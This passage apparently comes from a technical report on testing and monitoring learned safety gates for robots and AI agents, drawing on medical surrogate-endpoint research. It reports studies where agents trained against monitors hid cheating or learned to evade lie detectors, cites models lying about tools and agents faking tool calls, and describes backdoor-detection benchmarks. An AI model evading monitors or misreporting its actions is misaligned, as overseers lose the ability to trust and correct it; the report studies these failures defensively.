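Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives high blood pressure as an accepted surrogate for heart disease. High blood pressure was correlated with disease, and trials had also shown many times that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a new drug only had to lower blood pressure.

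A safety team that judges an intervention by whether the signal falls is using the signal as a surrogate for the outcome. One version of Landeg and Tambe's controller does this. It retreats until the predicted chance of failure is below 0.2, within fixed limits. At one alarm threshold, this version lowered π₀.₅'s success rate by 1.9 points, while a fixed retreat of 50 steps raised it by 0.8. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the longer retreats used up too much time.

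In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* gives the second condition in terms of the rate of failure over time. For a yes-or-no failure, it becomes

P(failure | S, Z) = P(failure | S),

where S is the surrogate and Z records whether the intervention took place. Once we know the score, knowing about the intervention must tell us nothing more about the risk.

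Suppose 20 of 100 robot runs have a high score and half of those fail, while 5% of the 80 low-scoring runs fail, for a total of 14 failures. An intervention then moves 15 runs from a high score to a low one. If those runs become as safe as the other low-scoring runs, the total drops to about 7. If they remain as dangerous as before, the total stays at 14, and the failure rate among low-scoring runs rises from 5% to 12%. Prentice's condition holds in the first case and fails in the second, but the scores are the same in both.

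*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. The standard is also hard to verify. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* tested it by checking whether treatment still affected five-year survival after accounting for whether the cancer had returned or the patient had died within two or three years. It found no significant remaining effect and counted the standard as met, but a trial that is too small can miss a remaining effect. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* recommends that researchers keep counting cancer deaths even when a surrogate is the main outcome. The equivalent for a robot is to keep counting collisions.

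The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows that drugs can improve a plausible surrogate and still increase deaths. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppressed those beats. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how the trial compared three such drugs with a placebo. The trial randomised patients only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that encainide and flecainide had more than doubled the death rate, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on those drugs compared with 26 among 743 on placebo.

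Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, explain how a treatment can improve a surrogate measure without improving the outcome. The surrogate may not be a cause of the outcome, the treatment may affect only one of several causes, or the treatment may do harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. Each has a counterpart in robots. For example, moving the arm back to a familiar position may lower a failure score while the dropped object stays on the floor, and it may also knock over something else.

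### When the signal becomes a target

An intervention changes a run after an alarm, whereas a planner or training process that minimises the signal searches for cases with low scores, including those where the score is wrongly low. This may be why collisions rose under Wang's uncertainty penalty.

A made-up signal shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10% of a planner's candidate routes are harmful. The signal scores nine tenths of the harmful routes above every harmless one, but the rest fall into a blind spot and get the lowest scores, so the AUC is 0.90. The planner generates several candidates at random and takes the one with the lowest score.

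| Candidates | Chance that the chosen route is harmful |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |

With five candidates, the signal halves the risk. With 50, at least one candidate falls into the blind spot 39% of the time, and the planner always chooses one that does. The held-out AUC is the same in every row.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they selected answers with the smaller models, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores continued to rise. For selection among n answers, they fitted

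R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in the large model's score, d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original ones, and α and β depend on the smaller model (this β is not the breakage rate). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). They define d² as the KL divergence, which for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or the best of about 147 answers.

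Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect this to the correlation that an admission test measures. Scale the signal and the harm so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the old policy, and let r be their correlation. The signal then equals r times the harm plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated part. A new policy can change the average of that unrelated part by at most √χ², where χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations. So

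reduction in harm ≥ (reduction in signal − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

The signal can't fall by more than √χ². At r = 0.3, Wang's cutoff, the formula guarantees a benefit only if the signal falls by more than 95% of that maximum, compared with 44% at r = 0.9. A signal that barely meets Wang's cutoff therefore gives almost no assurance that minimising it will reduce harm. The formula also explains why keeping the new policy close to the old one helps.

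In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one language model to check a coding agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward reduced cheating when the agent was optimized lightly against it. With more optimization, the agent still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions in its reasoning.

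Training on a safety signal can work, but it can also teach a model to evade the signal. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models using a lie detector that reads activations. In some settings, the models learned to evade the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. The same training produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when a penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

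Training can also disable a gate without any deception. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one score to decide both when a model should ask the user a question and which reasoning steps to concentrate on in training. The score is the average of the model's uncertainty and a learned risk estimate, both between 0 and 1, and the model asks when it reaches 0.65. A step with an uncertainty of 0.5 and a risk of 0.9 scores 0.70, so the model asks. If training lowers the uncertainty to 0.3, the score falls to 0.60 and the model goes ahead, even though the risk is still 0.9. Cai and colleagues report better safety scores across their benchmarks, so this weakness didn't outweigh the benefits there.

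### Tests to repeat with the new system

If a team only adds a gate to a fixed model, the model behaves as before until the first alarm, so the admission test remains valid up to that point. After the intervention, the robot may be in positions the test never covered. If the gate can fire again in the same run, the team should measure its true and false positive rates separately for the period after the first intervention.

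Using the signal in planning or training changes the system, so the admission test no longer describes it. The team needs runs from the new system, with labels that don't depend on the signal. It should check the AUC again, including among candidates from the same starting point. For a planner, it should also compare the failure rates of chosen routes and randomly picked routes, using the same number of candidates the planner will use in practice. In the made-up example, a test with five candidates would approve a planner that fails badly with 50.

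Many of the new labels should go to low-scoring cases, because optimisation moves failures there and rechecking only the alarms would miss them. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a 1% failure rate among low-scoring runs takes about 300 randomly chosen ones with no failures.

The operating threshold also needs new calibration runs, and the paired test needs repeating even if the signal works as well as before. For example, if training raised success on the hammer task from 54% to 80%, the correction would need to rescue failures at four times the rate it breaks successes, and the measured ratio of 2.18 would no longer be enough.

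## Monitoring the signal after deployment

A signal can pass every test before deployment and stop working a month later if, for example, the robot moves to another building or the developer updates the model. Noticing this is harder than running the admission test, because a working gate prevents many of the failures needed to measure how well the signal ranks them.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What reveals it | Labels needed |
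| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The robot moves to a building with glass walls | Comparing new inputs and scores with those from the calibration runs | None |
| Base rate | Attackers send an agent malicious instructions more often | The number of alarms, plus a check of how many are true | A few |
| Link between signal and outcome | The robot's brakes wear out, so the same distance is more dangerous | The AUC, and the failure rate at each level of the score | Many |
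| The system itself | The developer changes the model, its instructions or a sensor | A version log, and a fixed set of inputs that the team reruns every day | None to notice it, many to know whether the signal still works |

Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, but many are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image, arguably the mildest to a human eye, consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10 percentage points they allowed. A monitor that flags every unusual input would therefore give many needless warnings.

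A rise in the base rate of failures leaves the AUC unchanged if failures and harmless cases each look the same as before. It does make the gate fire more often, but so does a rise in the false positive rate. The earlier gate detects 90% of failures and fires on 1% of harmless cases, so it raises 1,089 alarms when 100 of 100,000 cases are failures. If failures become ten times as common, it raises 1,890 alarms, and 48% of them are true. If the false positive rate rises to 1.8% instead, it raises almost the same number, but only 5% are true. Checking 50 random alarms would be enough to distinguish the two.

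Worn brakes may not affect the AUC much either. If they make every distance more dangerous in the same proportion, failures still score higher than harmless cases, but the old threshold lets the robot get too close. The team would detect this problem only by comparing the failure rate at each score with the rate it measured before deployment.

An update to the system can cause the other three changes at once. Teams know about their own updates, but a supplier may change a model without telling them. Rerunning a few hundred saved inputs every day would show whether the scores have changed. The log should also count cases where the software never computed the signal, since Xu's testing software recorded skipped checks as passes.

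### Why the live AUC reacts slowly

Wang's fourth step is to keep computing the AUC as outcomes become known. Suppose the true AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.65. With 20 new failures and a very large number of harmless cases, Hanley and McNeil's standard error gives a 95% interval of about ±0.13 around 0.65, so 0.75 is still plausible.

The team needs about 52 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a single one-sided test at the 5% level, assuming it knows the old value of 0.75 exactly. If it estimated that value from a sample as large as the new one, it needs about 105 failures from before the change and 105 from after it. A robot that makes 100 runs a day and fails once in 1,000 runs would take about 520 days to produce 52 failures.

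Labels can also arrive late. If a coding agent deletes a file that nobody opens for a month, the action looks harmless until then. Using recent cases immediately would therefore label some failures as harmless. The team can leave these cases out until damage has had time to surface, but this delays every warning by the length of the wait.

### Outcomes that the gate hides

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 100 would do harm. The gate blocks 80 of the harmful actions and 200 harmless ones. The log records 20 harms among 9,720 completed actions, a rate of about 0.2%, compared with 1% without the gate. All 20 have scores below the threshold, because the gate stopped everything above it.

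An AUC calculated from this log can be far too low. The 10,000 actions form 990,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless action. In 776,000 of these pairs, the gate blocked the harmful action and allowed the harmless one, so the harmful action has the higher score. In 4,000, the reverse is true. If the order in the remaining pairs is random, the AUC over all the actions is 0.89. But the log contains outcomes only for actions the gate allowed, and the AUC over those is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

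Counting the harms that get through is simpler and still informative. If the gate starts to catch only 40 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 80, the count rises from 20 to 60. It also rises to 60 if the agent attempts three times as many harmful actions while the gate works as well as before, so the team also has to look at blocked actions to tell the two cases apart.

One remedy is to run the signal silently, computing the score without acting on it. The team then sees every outcome, but the signal doesn't prevent any failures. This is reasonable in a simulator, or where a failure only wastes time. A team can also run a new signal silently behind an existing gate, but the team still won't see what would have happened in the cases the gate blocks.

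Random review avoids most of that risk. The team picks some blocked and some allowed actions at random, and people who can't see the scores decide which were harmful. For the blocked actions, they have to judge what would have happened. If they review 100 of the 280 blocked actions and 500 of the 9,720 allowed ones, they should find about 29 harmful actions among the blocked ones and one among the allowed ones.

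Reweighting corrects for the different sampling rates. Each harmful action found in review counts as 1/π actions, where π was its chance of review. A blocked one counts as 2.8 and an allowed one as 19.4, which on average gives the correct totals of about 80 blocked and 20 allowed. But there is a 35% chance that reviewers find no harmful action among the 500 allowed ones they check, and the gate then appears to catch every harmful action. If they find three, it appears to catch only 58%.

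The team can get a more stable estimate by reviewing a larger share of the allowed actions that score just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Each action reviewed from the rest then has a large weight. If reviewers check 100 of 8,720 low-scoring actions and find one harmful, it adds about 87 to the estimated total.

Reweighting can't help with outcomes that had no chance of being observed. To see what blocked actions would do, the team would have to let a random few through. Allowing 5% of the 280 blocked actions would let through 14, about four of them harmful. That may be acceptable if the harm is a badly formatted file, but not if it is a deleted database.

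### A test that can run continuously

Even with good labels, frequent checks cause false warnings. If a team runs an independent test at the 5% level every week, it has a 93% chance of at least one false warning in a year. Adding new data to the old makes successive tests less independent, but repeating them still raises the chance of a false warning. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, recalculating a standard confidence bound as data arrived soon pushed its error rate above the intended 10%.

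The team uses a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. A simple bet shows how this works. A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets against the claim that the gate misses at most 10% of failures. After each failure, the gambler's money is multiplied by 2.8 if the gate missed it and by 0.8 if the gate caught it. At a miss rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. In a fair game without debt, the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. The team can therefore check the balance after every failure and warn when it reaches 20 euros, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false warning. If the true miss rate is 30%, the warning comes after a little over 20 failures on average.

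The full method also allows for uncertainty about how well the system worked before deployment:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, and a tolerance ε for how much the average loss may rise.
2. From held-out data, calculate an upper bound U on the old average loss.
3. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower bound L on the average loss since deployment, using a method that stays valid under continual checking.
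4. Raise a warning when L is above U + ε.

If each of the two bounds has an error rate of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false warning is at most 5%. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out cases, U was about 2.5 points above the measured loss. With a tolerance of 5 points, L had to exceed the old measured loss by about 7.5 points to trigger a warning. A threshold that high would be useless for a harm that occurs in 1% of cases, so a team that monitors rare failures should calculate the loss over failures alone, as in the bet.

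The AUC isn't an average over single cases, but a team can turn it into one by pairing each new failure with a random recent harmless case and recording a loss of 1 if the harmless case scores higher and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then 1 minus the AUC, so when the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.65, the average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Even with the best choice of bet and a known starting value, detecting this rise takes about 120 failures on average, compared with 52 for the single test. The extra failures are needed partly because the team can check at any time and partly because each failure is compared with only one harmless case.

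The guarantee requires the loss to have a known maximum, so a cost in money needs a cap. The cases must also be independent, which successive moments in one robot run are not. The labels must be correct and come from a representative sample of the cases the team cares about. If they come only from allowed actions, the test monitors only those.

A long good record can also delay the warning, because the test uses the average loss since deployment. Suppose the loss is 5% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 15%. The average needs another 1,000 cases to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and warning as soon as any of them does. This weakens the guarantee. False warnings will eventually occur, but the average time until the first is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the error rate of each test. Setting δ to 0.0001, for example, makes that average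 at least 10,000 steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a different construction and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

### Adding labels from a model

Labels from a second model can reduce the number that people have to provide. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the loss as

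average model-labelled loss on unlabelled cases + (average true loss − average model-labelled loss) on labelled cases.

Suppose a labelling model finds failures in 4% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On another 100 cases that people have also checked, the model finds failures in 3% and people find them in 6%. The estimated failure rate is 4 + (6 − 3) = 7%. Adding the difference between people and model corrects the model's bias, so a poor labelling model delays the warning but doesn't push the false-alarm rate above its limit.

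In Zhang and colleagues' test on a language model that answers questions, the method gave a modest gain over using true labels alone. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the true average error passed the permitted level at step 280. At each step they had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The method raised a warning at about step 500, and the version that used only true labels did so at about step 530. Both warnings would have come later under a stricter limit on false warnings, since by default they allowed a 25% chance of ever raising one. In an image test, a third method that used no true labels didn't raise a warning before the experiment ended.

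### Estimating accuracy without labels

A team with no live labels has to infer errors from the model's own outputs. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, do this for classifiers:

1. For each input, record signals such as the classifier's highest confidence, the entropy of its output and the gap between its two leading answers. Their version uses twelve.
2. On separate labelled data from the old conditions, train a logistic regression to predict from these signals whether the classifier's answer is correct.
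3. Apply it to the test data and to a batch of unlabelled live data. The average predicted chance of being correct is the estimated accuracy on each.
4. Test statistically whether live accuracy is at most a margin m below test accuracy. If the evidence is strong enough, the result is "suitable", and otherwise it is "inconclusive".

The filter reverses the burden of proof in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. With very little data, their test raises no warning, which a team could mistake for good news, whereas the filter returns "inconclusive".

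Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, with m set to zero. In about 8,400 of these experiments, the classifier's accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the new images, and the filter marked none of them as suitable. It made some mistakes when the drop was smaller.

The method fails if the logistic regression is wrong about the new data. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but the classifier remains confident in its wrong answers and the estimate is 88%. With a margin of 5 points, the filter may call the classifier suitable. This is the danger when the link between signal and outcome changes, and unlabelled data can't rule it out. Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample from time to time and correcting the margin:

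new margin = m + (overestimate on test data) − (overestimate on live data).

In the example, this is 5 + 0 − 8 = −3, so the estimated live accuracy would have to be at least 93%, and 88% no longer passes. The paper's experiments didn't apply this correction. The paper also says the filter isn't designed for changes in the base rate, users who try to deceive it, or applications where a single error can be catastrophic.

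Accuracy is also the wrong measure for most gates. In the example with 10,000 actions, the gate has 20 misses and 200 false alarms, so its accuracy is 97.8%. A gate that never fires would make 100 mistakes on the same actions, so its accuracy would be 99%. A label-free monitor of the gate's accuracy could therefore report an improvement after the gate stopped firing.

### Do estimates from before release carry over?

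Good forecasts would reduce the need for live labels, at least at first. A model may show no failures in 1,000 test queries and still fail when it receives a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk by measuring the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test query, even if it usually refuses, and then extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries.

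The formula assumes that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has p = 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 3.1, or p = 4.6%, for 10,000 queries, and doing so once more gives p = 13% for 100,000.

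Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This accuracy is useful for a rare event, but too low for setting a threshold. The test and deployment queries came from the same artificial source, so the method has not been tested on users who change their behaviour once they know the model.

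OpenAI has compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with its behaviour in real use (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model labelled these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and later labelled real conversations with the released model in the same way. The table shows the rates of six of these kinds for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

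| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. Its observed rate was 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behave. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly.

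Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were better on 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they were better on 8. This makes the simulation more useful for finding out what an update will change than for predicting exact rates. The team finalized the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results.

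For a typical category, rates varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) may explain some of this. Any forecast base rate used to set a gate's threshold should therefore be checked against live data within the first weeks. Simulations will probably still miss rare disasters, such as a failure that happens once in ten million conversations when only one million are simulated.

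### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Medicine has a well-documented case of a signal that didn't carry over to deployment. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers then found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

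Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give some likely reasons. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Its developers also tested it against labels that didn't come from clinical criteria. These are faults in the original test, so the case is more an example of a signal being used in new places than of one slowly getting worse.

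Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic recommends disregarding such early scores, which vary too much. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If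 we count them as misses, the detection rate there falls from 60% to 42%.

Alerts from the new version were active during the study, which could have affected the labels. A patient counted as having a suspected infection if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites, so any such effect was probably small.

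By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, three years after its replacement came out.

### What to do when a monitor raises a warning

Monitoring helps only if a warning leads someone to act. The team should decide on the responses before deployment, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. A simple plan could have three levels:

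| Level | Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | Inputs, scores or the number of alarms leave their usual range | Label extra random cases within days |
| Restrict | Labels show that the gate misses more failures than the team allowed | Lower the threshold, use the fallback signal or remove risky permissions |
| Stop | A severe failure gets past the gate, or the software can't compute any tested signal | Halt the system until someone finds the cause |

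The fallback signal needs its own admission test and operating threshold, because there will be no time to run the test or set the threshold once the main signal has failed. It should also be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the main signal. Two probes that read the same activations may both break when the model's weights change, while a list of forbidden commands would still work. The robot could fall back on lidar and brake at a fixed distance. Human review as a fallback for an agent needs testing too, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected few of the dangerous commands.

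After any change to the model, its system prompt, its tools or its sensors, teams should repeat the tests required after training on the signal, with new labels and new calibration runs. They must also restart the sequential test, because the old system's good results could otherwise obscure the new one's failures. Often, too few live failures will accumulate before the next update. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1, and the robot described earlier would have had three failures in a month. Teams that update often will have to rely on simulators and staged failures.

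Finally, the plan should name who may switch the gate off. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the system or lower the threshold immediately, since a mistake would only cause some needless stops. Raising the threshold or disabling the gate can allow harm, so it should require a second person who isn't responsible for the system's output, a written reason and a set time for the gate to come back on automatically. A coding agent must not have write access to the gate's settings. While the gate is off, the software should keep recording the scores so that the team can compare them with outcomes it couldn't have observed with the gate on.

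## What a common checklist could contain

Medicine, car-making and software engineering already have checklists that overlap with the five steps. Most of them require a team to record certain information or to set its own limits, but almost none specify how good a signal has to be.

### Existing checklists and who sets the limits

Two medical checklists resemble the first three steps. One, STARD-AI, is for studies of diagnostic tests that use AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a minimum set of criteria for reporting, with 18 items that are new or changed since the 2015 version. The checklist includes the reference standard (medicine's term for the outcome label) and the test's accuracy with a confidence interval. It also includes how the researchers defined the cut-off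 for a positive result, why they chose it, and whether they chose it in advance.

TRIPOD+AI does the same for models that predict a patient's risk. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask studies to state the outcome, the time horizon, the origin of any threshold, and the performance in important subgroups. They say the checklist doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model and isn't a tool for judging quality, so a study could report an AUC of 0.55 and still comply with every item. Neither checklist covers what happens when doctors act on the result. Clinical trials that test this have their own guideline, CONSORT-AI.

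The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews limits that the manufacturer proposes. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a medical device can submit a plan that describes future changes to its software, how it will validate them, and their possible impact. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the plan has to include metrics, acceptance criteria and statistical methods. For example, the maker of a sepsis model might promise to release a retrained version only if its AUC on recent patients is at least 0.80.

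UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, also lets the manufacturer set the numbers. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough, and safety performance indicators, which compare measurements with limits. If the safety case claims that a robot stops well short of people, an indicator might be the number of stops within 20 centimetres of a person, with a limit of one per 1,000 hours. If the robot exceeds that limit, the claim is wrong and somebody has to revise it. A gate's miss rate would make a good indicator because it covers many hours, whereas a safety signal scores a single moment. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also calls for a safety argument and for checks that continue during operation.

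Article 72 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written monitoring plan. The original text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template listing the plan's contents. An amendment in July 2026 replaced the template with guidance, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The template would have been the closest thing in the Act to a compulsory list of fields for the monitoring step.

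The duty's start date is unclear. The same timeline gives 2 December 2027 for the requirements on systems in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices and toys. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as applying to many Annex I products since 2 August 2026. Both could be right if the postponement covers the design requirements but not the monitoring duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendment, cites late technical standards as one reason for changing the timetable.

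The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Software now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A learned gate that brakes a robot to protect people would meet this definition, but the same software sold only for efficiency would not. The product laws that cover a robot also affect whether the requirements apply to it.

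Two voluntary documents are broader. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to decide in advance which risks they will accept, evaluate the models, monitor them after release and, in most cases, use outside evaluators. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes measurement and monitoring but lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Both cover whole models or systems, so a team would have to work out how to apply them to a gate.

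Software teams have had their own checklist since 2017, when Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google published *The ML Test Score*. It has 28 tests, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with 7 points in three sections and 1 in monitoring scores 1. One test checks whether the metrics a team measures before release correlate with the effects it cares about after release, which is close to an admission test.

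Microsoft's *ML model production checklist* is simpler. It covers whether the model beats a baseline, whether the team can obtain true labels in production, how the team will monitor drift, and whether it has set "hard limits" for performance, speed and cost. The checklist doesn't suggest values for those limits.

The table compares the instruments. "Partly" means that an instrument asks for something broader that would include the step.

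| Instrument | Label | Association | Threshold | Intervention | Monitoring | Who sets the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STARD-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Nobody |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Nobody |
| FDA change plan | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Manufacturer, with FDA review |
| UL 4600 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Manufacturer, with independent assessment |
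| ISO/PAS 8800 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Manufacturer |
| AI Act, Article 72 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Provider |
| EU code of practice | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Developer |
| NIST framework | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Each organisation |
| ML Test Score | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Points for testing, none for accuracy |
| Microsoft checklist | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Each team |

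None of the ten explicitly requires comparing outcomes with and without the intervention, although a good safety case or FDA plan might include this comparison. This is a serious gap because interventions on robots and agents have often failed to help even when the signal was good.

### Task cards and four checks

ObserverBench, the source of the authorisation test in which a perfect AUC led to a badly spent budget, comes closer to what a safety signal needs. Erramilli builds each test around two written records. The task card describes the decision and stays the same for every signal in the comparison:

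- **Target:** what the signal should predict.
- **Information and integrity:** what the signal may read, and who could alter, delay or fake it.
- **Actions:** what the gate can do.
- **Decision rule and loss:** how scores become actions, and what each mistake costs.
- **Operating conditions:** the kinds of input, the share of attacks and the budget for interventions.

The observer card describes what the signal reads, how its developers fitted and calibrated it, what access to the model it needs, and when it is known to fail. The evaluator keeps the test labels so that a team can't tune its submitted scores to match them.

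The medical checklists have no integrity entry, which matters more for an agent than for a scanner. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, they faked some of their tool calls, according to an investigation that Erramilli cites. A signal based on an agent's own account of its actions would be unreliable in such a case.

*PhenoBench* (2026), a benchmark for health data, also uses task cards. Contributors must define the baseline before they see held-out results. They must also compare each card with the code that implements it, which guards against cards that describe tests nobody ran.

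For signals that come from inside a language model, Erramilli proposes four checks before anyone claims that the signal helps:

1. Is the model's ordinary output enough? If so, there is no need for a probe.
2. Is the input enough? A classifier trained on the text with the same labels may do just as well.
3. Does the signal remain when nobody asks the model for a verdict? If not, the question itself may have created it.
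4. Does the signal work with the attack rate, budget, groups and costs of the real job?

The first check would have settled the authorisation test, because the model's output score was almost as good as the true answer. The probes did better on a second test, in which a monitor reads solutions to programming problems, some of which contain a working backdoor, and a reviewer inspects the 2% with the highest scores. The table shows the AUC of each signal and the average number of backdoors that got past the reviewer, out of about 15, when 1% of solutions had one.

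| Signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, no verdict requested | 0.979, 2.7 missed | 0.944, 4.9 missed | 0.936, 6.6 missed |
| Probe, verdict requested | 0.953, 3.9 missed | 0.969, 2.2 missed | 0.977, 2.0 missed |
| Classifier on all ten output scores | 0.830, 9.2 missed | 0.913, 4.4 missed | 0.940, 5.1 missed |
| Text classifier | 0.868, 9.1 missed | 0.868, 9.1 missed | 0.868, 9.1 missed |
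| Model's own rating, basic prompt | 0.786, 11.9 missed | 0.809, 14.9 missed | 0.876, 12.2 missed |

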